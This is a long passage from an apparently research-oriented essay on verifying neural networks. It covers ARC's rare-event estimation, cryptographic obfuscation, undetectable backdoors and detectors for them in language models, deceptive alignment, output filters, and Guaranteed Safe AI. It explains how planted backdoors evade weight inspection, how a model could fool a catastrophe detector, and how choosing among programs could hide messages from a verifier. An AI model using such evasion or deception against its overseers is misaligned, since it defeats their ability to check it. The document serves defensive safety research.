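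On random networks, the advantage grows as events become rarer. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit in the last layer exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Their error stayed below 30% of the true probability for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which are about 100 times rarer than an event expected once in that many runs. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about 1 in 57 million. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's earlier work, reports that methods which use a model's internals also beat naive sampling on rare events, but that methods which searched for inputs likely to cause the event did even better.

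The estimate is intended for use in training. Ordinary training may never encounter a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, so it may never adjust the weights to prevent it. A developer with a good estimate of the failure's probability could adjust the weights to lower that estimate, even if nobody had ever seen the failure.

### What an estimate lacks

An estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of it. Suppose that, in the example with three conditions, a hidden trigger makes all three hold together for one input in a billion. Each condition would still hold for about one input in a million, so the estimate would remain 10^−18, but the true probability would be a billion times higher. A sound verifier that did not know about the trigger would fail to find a proof, whereas the estimator would return a reassuringly low number.

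The matching sampling principle is a claim about average accuracy across contexts and, in the version for trained networks, across the randomness of training too, so it does not limit the error for any particular network. Training against an estimate adds to the risk, because training can lower the estimate by exploiting its errors as well as by making the model safer. ARC accepts that the estimator would have to withstand this exploitation.

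In a compact proof, a false explanation only weakens the bound. ARC, however, allows the explanation π to contain claims that the estimator cannot check, such as that training produced unusually unlucky weights. The estimate is then only as trustworthy as the process that produced π.

An estimate still requires a specification. ARC imagines a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a group of AI systems that investigate each output slowly and carefully. If the model can fool the detector, even a perfect estimate measures the wrong thing. ARC proposes flagging outputs that look good for an unusual reason. But the 2026 overview acknowledges that its author cannot say how this would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either.

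### Who finds the explanation?

The principle is useful only if someone can find π. ARC plans to run an explanation-finding program alongside training, using about as much computation as the training. The program would record structure as it forms in the weights. People would not need to understand the result, which could be as long as the list of parameters.

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 considers this step the most likely to fail. One worry is how the program would allocate its computation. A model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A program that searches for the best explanation might use its computation to derive Newton's theory and never analyze the part of the model responsible for planning deception.

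Some facts also have no explanation inside the model. The model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and an explanation has to take this as given. But an explanation that also takes as given that the model behaves well when asked to explains nothing that matters for safety. The same problem arises when the model relies on a search engine, hires people or builds another AI system, since the explanation would then depend on the goals of others.

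The former researcher also doubts that every mathematical regularity has a simple reason. According to the Hadamard conjecture, a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and found none.

Since 2026, ARC has held the bolder view that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation, so the program does not need to choose what to explain. For example, the estimator should be able to calculate how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. One explanation of roughly the model's size should be enough to answer typical questions about the model. The estimator would handle the remaining unstructured details by calculating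 for longer.

ARC accepts learning facts about the world from samples. According to the 2026 overview, training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people and may have shaped them to deceive, but nothing has shaped the data in that way. ARC also expects the program to favor simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so the program should derive it from smaller facts instead of assuming it. ARC concedes that its methods cannot guarantee the safety of other AI systems the model builds.

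These replies make the goal clearer but also more demanding, because ARC can no longer set aside a difficult fact about a computation as something that needs no explanation. How to find and write down the structure in a trained network remains an open problem. ARC's best guess is to describe a network by short programs that could have produced it. For AlphaZero, a network that plays board games, such a program could combine the rules of the games with a learning algorithm. The overview calls many of these ideas half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

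Another reason to watch the training process is that the finished weights may hide a network's structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, ARC's methods could not recover the structure from the weights alone.

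## Can a network contain behaviour that no efficient inspection would find?

In cryptography, an obfuscator is a program that rewrites another program so that it computes the same function but its code no longer makes sense to a reader. An obfuscator would let developers make a network of their choice hard to analyse, whereas NP-hardness means only that some networks are hard to verify. The theory of obfuscation covers logic circuits, which always finish and have finitely many inputs, so it limits static analysis even where Rice's theorem does not apply.

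### What code can and cannot hide

An ideal obfuscator would turn a program into a "virtual black box", meaning that someone who could only run the program on inputs of their choice could work out anything a reader could efficiently work out from its code. Static analysis would then have no advantage over testing. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

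A program with two long secret numbers, α and β, shows the basic idea. If the input is α, it returns β. If the input is the text of a program, it runs that program on α for a limited time and returns 1 if the answer is β. Otherwise it returns 0. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the program its own text and get 1. A tester without the code would have to guess one of the secret numbers, so in practice the tester sees only zeros and cannot tell the program from one that always returns 0.

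The proof for circuits is more elaborate because a circuit's input is too short to hold the circuit's own description. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, then for some circuits, someone who reads any scrambled version can recover the original source code, while someone who can only test the circuit on inputs cannot predict one particular bit of that code better than by guessing.

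Barak and colleagues used these circuits to test another finite counterpart of Rice's theorem. They conjectured that any semantic property an algorithm can efficiently decide from a circuit's description can also be decided efficiently just by running the circuit. They left this conjecture open but disproved a version in which the algorithm only has to be right about a certain family of circuits. That version resembles the task of analysing learned networks, where an analyst only has to be right about trained networks.

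Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose one circuit always outputs 0, and another of the same size outputs 1 only when its input satisfies a certain logic formula. If no input satisfies the formula, the two circuits compute the same function, so no efficient algorithm can identify which scrambled version came from the circuit with the formula noticeably better than by guessing.

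With unlimited time, an obfuscator can meet this definition by listing all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and returning the first that computes the same function as the original. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to meet the definition efficiently for all polynomial-size circuits, provided that four assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems hold.

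The definition gives no guarantee about circuits that compute different functions. But Barak and colleagues prove that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides essentially as much as any other could. Suppose a different method hides some fact about a circuit. Applying the obfuscator to that method's output keeps the fact hidden, since readers could have applied it themselves. The result still computes the original function, so no efficient reader can distinguish it from an obfuscated copy of the original circuit, provided the two circuits were padded to the same size before obfuscation. Obfuscating the original circuit directly must therefore hide the fact too.

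Under stated assumptions about cryptography and the network's design, some networks can carry planted behaviour that inspecting their weights does not reveal. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022, as did Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). These results are compatible with the no-coincidence conjecture, which claims that a short explanation exists, not that anyone can find it.

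### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger. A defender who cannot find the backdoor in the weights may still recognise the trigger when someone uses it, and block the output. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to define when this is possible. The game concerns a class of functions that return 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

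1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, f*, which must differ from f at x* but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to tell which. The defender has the function's full description and can run it on other inputs.

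The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger x*, because defence could otherwise be impossible. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 for a single input, its code, and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could make it the code of f and give f* a different random code. In both cases, the defender would receive a function with a random code and an unrelated random input, so it could not tell the cases apart.

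If computing time is unlimited, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers. The best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Functions that output 1 when a number exceeds a threshold θ have d = 1, because none of them can give 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001, the attacker can only move θ past the trigger, which also changes every answer in between. The trigger must then lie within 0.001 of θ, which happens at most 0.2% of the time. Even a defender who never raises an alarm wins at least 99.9% of games.

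Suppose a class of functions can produce any combination of answers on a million equally likely inputs. An attacker can then reverse one answer and leave the others unchanged. If the original answers were random, the reversed one does not stand out, and the defender can only guess.

The general defence learns from the given function's answers on random inputs, predicts the answer for the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the actual answer is different. If ε is small, the sample probably contains no altered answers, so the prediction follows the original function. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes failures rarer.

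This can take exponential time in general, but it is efficient for any class that is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class from examples to any desired accuracy. Some classes are defendable but not efficiently learnable. For example, no efficient algorithm can learn functions whose answers come from a huge random table, but any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no other function in the class that nearly matches f.

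Reading the mechanism can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the tree has polynomial size and inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the checks on the way to the leaf.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−40, about one in a trillion. The trigger's paths through f and f* must together check at least 40 bits, because f and f* also disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits, and with fewer bits they would disagree too often. In f, at most one random input in 2^20 reaches any given leaf at depth 20 or more, so with 1,000 leaves, less than 0.1% of inputs go that deep. The trigger's path through f is therefore nearly always shorter than 20, which makes its path through f* longer than 20. A defender who flags any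 input that reaches depth 20 has false-alarm and miss rates below 0.1%.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of running it on other inputs. The idea is hard to extend. A defender who checks a logic formula for unusual combinations of signals at single gates can miss an alteration. Thomas Read found an altered formula that differs from the original on only one input, even though random inputs produce each combination at every gate at least an eighth of the time. The same formula can be written in another way that contains a signal that almost never occurs, so the defender might have to rewrite the formula first.

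If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size. An attacker can change a circuit's answer to one input so that no polynomial-time defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger. The result also applies to ReLU networks, since they can imitate circuits. It does not rule out defences for narrower classes, and Christiano and colleagues left the case of shallow circuits open.

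### How well detectors work

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, began developing detectors for backdoors in finished models in 2020, mainly for users who cannot see how a model was trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis is static and looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when analysts have similar ones for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach.

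*Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early detector that classified 69.7% of models correctly in the first round of TrojAI and 82.4% in the second, where random guessing would score 50%. Both false alarms and missed trojans count as errors in these figures. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and Reese and colleagues consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

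*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without prior knowledge of the trigger. Models often memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner looks for traces of those examples in the model's output. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, generates text under 510 different settings, and collects strings that keep recurring. It then tests each string for signs of a trigger, such as a sharp drop in the variety of the model's output. The scanner needs access to the weights, but its method is dynamic analysis because it runs the model.

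According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, a miss rate of 12%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). If that rate were 5% and one public model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would flag about 88 compromised models and about 5,000 clean ones.

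Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says that backdoors with more varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Their method trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely include the trigger, so the copy does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

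Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the rankings for eight models with planted backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random orders averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The method gives an auditor a list of prompts to investigate and does not decide whether a model is compromised, so these scores are not error rates. They also made sure that the pool included some prompts related to the triggers, which an auditor could not do deliberately without knowing the trigger.

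A detector can also monitor a model's outputs while it is in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, so all the errors were missed detections. It describes the system as ready for production, although the test used only one backdoored model.

Detection is much easier when the trigger is known. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), sparse autoencoder features separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so finding one may not be enough to remove a backdoor.

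### From planted to learned behaviour

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of being in training and to act differently otherwise. Here f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. However, f* and x* both result from the training data and the network's design, whereas in the backdoor setting an attacker chooses f* and x* is chosen at random. This makes a defence that relies on learning less convincing, because a similar learning process may have produced the deception.

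A malicious designer can choose weights to defeat inspection, but ordinary training adjusts weights to improve the outputs on training examples, and making the mechanism unreadable does not usually improve those outputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore think their obfuscated circuits are unlikely to arise from ordinary training, though they have not proved this. They consider it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in the looser sense that its workings are hard to reverse-engineer.

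Training can also hide behaviour if developers penalise whatever their detectors find. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training, meant to remove backdoors, made them harder to detect. Nobody designed the network to hide the backdoor from that training, but the training stopped correcting the model once the backdoor no longer affected its output on the training examples.

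Some hidden behaviour arises without anyone designing it. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", flaws that models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even honestly trained networks of the type they study contain pairs of different inputs with unusually similar outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. Such pairs are unlikely to cause accidents, because if they turned up regularly in ordinary use, running the network would be an efficient way to find them.

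The greater danger is learned behaviour triggered by a condition that is absent from tests but common later, such as a future date. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such a condition, for example that the year is 2028, by working backwards from a known harmful action. They succeeded with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Methods that find planted backdoors may not find behaviour that a model developed by itself. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised examples that were used to plant the backdoor, and these may not exist if nobody planted the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues use a method that does not need such examples. They also tested it on behaviour they had not planted, political censorship in Qwen2.5, where its ranking scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

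Developers who inspect their own models can examine the training data and the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. Christiano and colleagues note that even their obfuscated circuits would be easy to defend for someone who knew the secret key used to make them. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger lacks this information and cannot assume that the weights came from ordinary training.

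## Can networks be designed so that they can be verified?

Developers can make a network easier to verify by choosing its training method, design or task with the proof in mind. The seL4 team similarly changed its code to simplify the proof. The most direct approach for a network is to include the verifier's bounds in its training.

### Training against the bounds

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong it is on the training examples. Certified training also uses bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on the loss if each example changed within stated limits.

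Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog a score of 6 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". If every colour value may change slightly, the bounds might guarantee only that "dog" scores at least 3 and "cat" at most 4. The network may label every altered photograph correctly, but the bounds allow a case in which "cat" wins, so they prove nothing. Certified training calculates a loss for this worst case as well, and minimises

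(1 − κ) · (loss for the actual scores) + κ · (loss for the worst scores that the bounds allow)

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Training can reduce the second loss because it can calculate how each weight affects the bounds. Once the lowest possible score for "dog" is above the highest possible score for "cat", the bounds themselves are a proof.

Networks trained to be easier to verify are usually less accurate. Training can tighten the bounds by shrinking weights or by leaving more ReLUs always on or always off, and both restrict what the network can compute. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. In Kaulen's tests, the network with the highest certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 labeled only 84% correctly. For changes of up to 8/255, a leading method published in 2023 by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reached an ordinary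 accuracy of about 53% and a certified accuracy of about 35%. Part of this loss would occur even if no verifier were used, because a network whose output is unaffected by small changes must also be insensitive to some details that would help it classify.

For some functions, this approach cannot fully work, whatever the weights are. When a network computes the larger of two numbers exactly and both inputs lie between 0 and 10, even linear relaxation allows an output of 15. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that for every ReLU network that computes this function, relaxations that treat each unit separately give loose bounds on some ranges of inputs.

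Certified training also needs a specification before training begins, and researchers have mostly used robustness to small changes.

### Learning a program instead of weights

A learned system is easier to analyse if it is a readable program. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers under restrictions that let them convert each finished network into an equivalent Python program. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, leave out the network and search for a program directly. Their programs are in C-RASP, a small language that can count how many positions so far in a text meet a condition, much as attention can. This program checks whether brackets match:

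1. L is the number of "(" so far.
2. R is the number of ")" so far.
3. V is true if R is greater than L.
4. D is true if V has never been true and L equals R.

The program accepts a text if D is true at the end. In "())(", L and R are both 2 at the end, but V was true after the third character, so the program rejects the text.

Jiang and colleagues find such programs by starting with one program and repeatedly making a small random change, such as replacing "and" with "or". They keep changes that reduce errors on 1,000 labelled examples, and occasionally keep one that increases them to avoid getting stuck. For 13 of 18 test languages, the search found a program that was right on every example, including those held back for testing.

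To prove that a property holds for texts of every length, researchers translate the C-RASP program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and give it to a verifier called Kind 2. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one text, so Kind 2 cannot always give an answer. But a developer who is free to choose the program can discard one for which Kind 2 gives no answer and try another.

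Jiang and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they looked for a smaller program that accepts exactly the same texts as a given one. Whenever Kind 2 found a text on which the two differed, they added it to the examples and searched again. This produced a smaller program, proved equivalent to the original, for 15 of the 18 languages within five minutes. In the second, they looked for a program that fit the examples and accepted only texts that a partial specification allowed. They found one for 11 languages.

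All these languages are simple patterns such as matching brackets or "more a's than b's". C-RASP cannot express whether the number of a's is even, and the search never got above 80% accuracy on the training examples for such languages. Other researchers conjecture that C-RASP captures exactly the patterns that transformers can learn from short texts and apply correctly to longer ones. Even if this is true, a proof about a C-RASP program gives no guarantee about a transformer trained on the same examples.

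### Removing most of the connections

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the most extreme case, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore had few enough connections for a reader to follow. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a particular task.

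One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Two units in the first feedforward layer detect quotation marks and distinguish single from double. A later attention head then copies the opening mark's type to the end of the text. Across the tasks tested, circuits like this one were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

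The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Making the sparse models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also obtained preliminary results with a method for explaining an existing ordinary model by connecting a sparse model to it.

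Gao and colleagues tested the circuits in the usual way, on sample texts with the rest of the network fixed at average values, so the results are not guaranteed to hold for other texts. Sparse connections should help with slicing, because an analyst can discard every unit that has no path to the chosen output. But sparsity does not make verification easy in the worst case, so researchers still need to test whether verifiers do better on these models.

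### Systems that must stop

Melo and colleagues conclude from their undecidability argument that developers should build guarantees into an AI system's architecture. They propose starting with a finite set of parts and operations that have a proved property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. The simplest example is halting, since a network of 100 layers always halts if each layer does.

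Many other properties do not carry over so easily from the parts to the whole network. If each layer can at most double a small change in its input, ten layers in sequence can make the change up to 1,024 times as large. Two harmless components can also be harmful together, for example if one lists ingredients and the other turns any list into instructions. The rules for combining parts therefore need a separate proof for each property.

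An ordinary generation loop may never produce the token that ends a text, so developers set a maximum number of steps to guarantee that it stops. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent can lose this guarantee, because another loop calls the model repeatedly. They suggest a counter for the whole system, or a built-in parameter that forces the output to a fixed final value after a certain number of steps. They want the number of possible states to be closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000, with about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine each final state.

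They also suggest penalising a system during training for running too long, with a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. This gives the system a reason to stop but, unlike a counter, doesn't guarantee that it will. A counter also has to cover everything the system starts, because stopping the system would not stop a copy it had launched on another computer.

### Filtering the output

Stopping does not make a system safe, but it means that another program can check each finished output. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that uses a judge function J, which receives the input i and the model's output o and approves or rejects the pair:

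- if J(i, o) approves, the system returns o;
- otherwise, it returns a default output that J is known to approve for that input.

The proof takes one line, because the system can return only outputs that J approves. It works for any model that always stops, including one with an undetectable backdoor, without inspecting the weights. However, running J takes extra computation, and the system loses useful answers when it replaces them with the default.

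However, the filter guarantees only what J can express. Suppose J receives only the question and the answer, and a user asks at noon and again at midnight whether a shop is open. J must give the answer "yes" the same verdict both times, however much computing power it has, because it isn't given the time of day. J also judges one output at a time, so it can approve each step of a plan that is harmful as a whole.

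If J is itself a trained network, the one-line proof still holds, but it shows only that J approved the output. An attacker can still get a harmful text through by finding one that J approves. The system also needs a safe default, which is easy for a chatbot that can decline to answer but harder for a control system that has to keep an aircraft flying. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main practical difficulty.

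### Verifying what the network produces

For some outputs, J can be an ordinary proof checker. Suppose a language model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. A small, trusted checker then accepts the proof or rejects the program. Checking the proof is mechanical, even if finding it took great skill, so the developer does not need to understand or trust the model.

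*May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter, describes a prototype that uses a language model to write programs that open files. A common weakness in such programs lets an attacker supply a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. The prototype automatically adds a condition to every dangerous instruction, and the language model must prove that the condition holds whenever the instruction runs, so the user does not have to write a specification in formal logic. The prototype produced code that provably avoids the weakness in a single attempt, using about 3,350 tokens, while code from GPT-4 did not avoid it.

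Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls the general method "vericoding" and reports that it produced verified code 82% of the time in Dafny (a language with a built-in verifier), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean (a language for writing formal proofs). These figures date from November 2025, so current models may do better. Failed attempts need not be dangerous, because a developer can refuse to run any program without a proof. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, announces new benchmarks with 7,141 examples in Lean and 2,334 in Verus, a verifier for Rust. According to the announcement, methods that let models prove mathematical theorems do not transfer directly to proofs about software.

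A model can communicate through its choice of program, even when the program is proven to meet its specification. If 1,024 versions of a program all meet the specification, the model can hide a ten-bit message in its choice among them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The model can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for tasks such as sorting numbers, but most software has many correct versions. For such software, Ammann proposes limiting how much information the choice can carry.

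This approach replaces the network with software, so it helps only where software can do the job. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but does not think explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also argues that restricting AI systems to the role of tools is unstable, because a simple loop that repeatedly asks a tool which action to take next and carries it out turns the tool into an agent.

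### Adding a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from software to actions in the physical world. Its framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier guarantees that, according to the world model, the system or a particular output meets the specification.

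The world model lets a verifier predict an output's effects, which Melo and colleagues' judge function cannot do. The output "open valve 3" does not by itself show whether opening the valve is safe, but a verifier with a model of the pipes can calculate the resulting pressure. In many versions of the framework, a "gatekeeper" lets a powerful AI system's output reach the world only if it comes with a valid proof.

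The world model can predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one. A model of a power grid might predict only that demand will lie between 20 and 40 gigawatts, and the verifier would then have to prove the plan safe for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour the same way, checking the plan against a whole set of possible behaviours. The wider the range, the more likely it is to include what actually happens, but the fewer plans the verifier can prove safe.

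The guarantee can also be weaker than a proof that nothing goes wrong. It may be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes correct if the computation runs long enough. Ammann acknowledges that the estimate may be wrong at any given time because the calculation may have missed some possibilities.

Errors in the world model weaken all these guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a plan is provably safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

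One remedy is to verify only a short period at a time. The AI system is paired with a cautious backup controller, and the verifier has to prove only that the backup could recover from any state the AI system reaches in its next few steps. If the verifier finds no proof, the backup takes over. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when they differ.

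### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that building provably compliant systems is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Andrew Dickson and software-testing tool developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds both object that the proofs would leave the hardest part undone.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that engineers verified software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Nobody has proved that self-driving cars will not crash either, despite years of investment.

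His main example is a machine that synthesises DNA and provably cannot produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

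Ammann replies that a guarantee does not need this precision. To rule out infection, one could check whether any viral protein can interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but a check can be sound and still raise false alarms. This answers the demand for a complete simulation, but the check is still beyond current abilities, and Ammann accepts that the wider biosecurity plan it belongs to is too. The check also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell, so the sequence would not have to get in by itself.

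In the discussion of Ammann's essay, Omohundro proposes a much easier specification. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the specification would require only a proof that the machine never makes anything else. This avoids having to define harm, but the board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers must wait for its approval before using a new one.

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that someone who receives a proof about a world model still has to be convinced that the model matches the world, so the proof moves the problem without solving it. He would rather spend the time identifying specific threats and asking why each would or would not occur. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions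 down, but doing so does not make them more likely to be true.

Some of the disagreement is about what advocates promise. Dickson thinks they promise a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 framework allows specifications that include a probability of harm. Hatfield-Dodds considers it intractable to verify the weights of large models. Ammann largely agrees, since the framework verifies outputs, not the large model itself. Ammann also accepts that the framework is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal safety specification. The framework suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

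This makes the proposal more credible but much narrower, as Hatfield-Dodds complains in his reply to Ammann. He writes that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. He calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. I think he is wrong, however, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is how an operator would discover that the model has failed.

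Dickson's last objection is that, even with a perfect proof, a customer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them, or the chatbot at the other end of an internet connection, is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests using cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware, though the customer then has to trust that hardware.

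### Where the programme stands in 2026

ARIA, a British government research agency, funds this work through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed and Ammann now leads. The original plan was to show that AI could safely run systems such as energy grids through a gatekeeper, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

The plan has changed because AI progressed faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team to train specialised AI systems for this work because general models would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems, which were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to general chat access. ARIA had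 wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million to open-source tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. One candidate is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which would limit what a human or AI attacker could do but would not restrict AI systems elsewhere. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its largest claims are still goals.

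If AI agents write most of the code and the proofs, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. Ammann's thesis therefore includes tools that search for surprising consequences of a specification and show them to a human reviewer. For the sorting specification that didn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, such a tool might produce a program that always returns an empty list, along with a valid proof that the program meets the specification.
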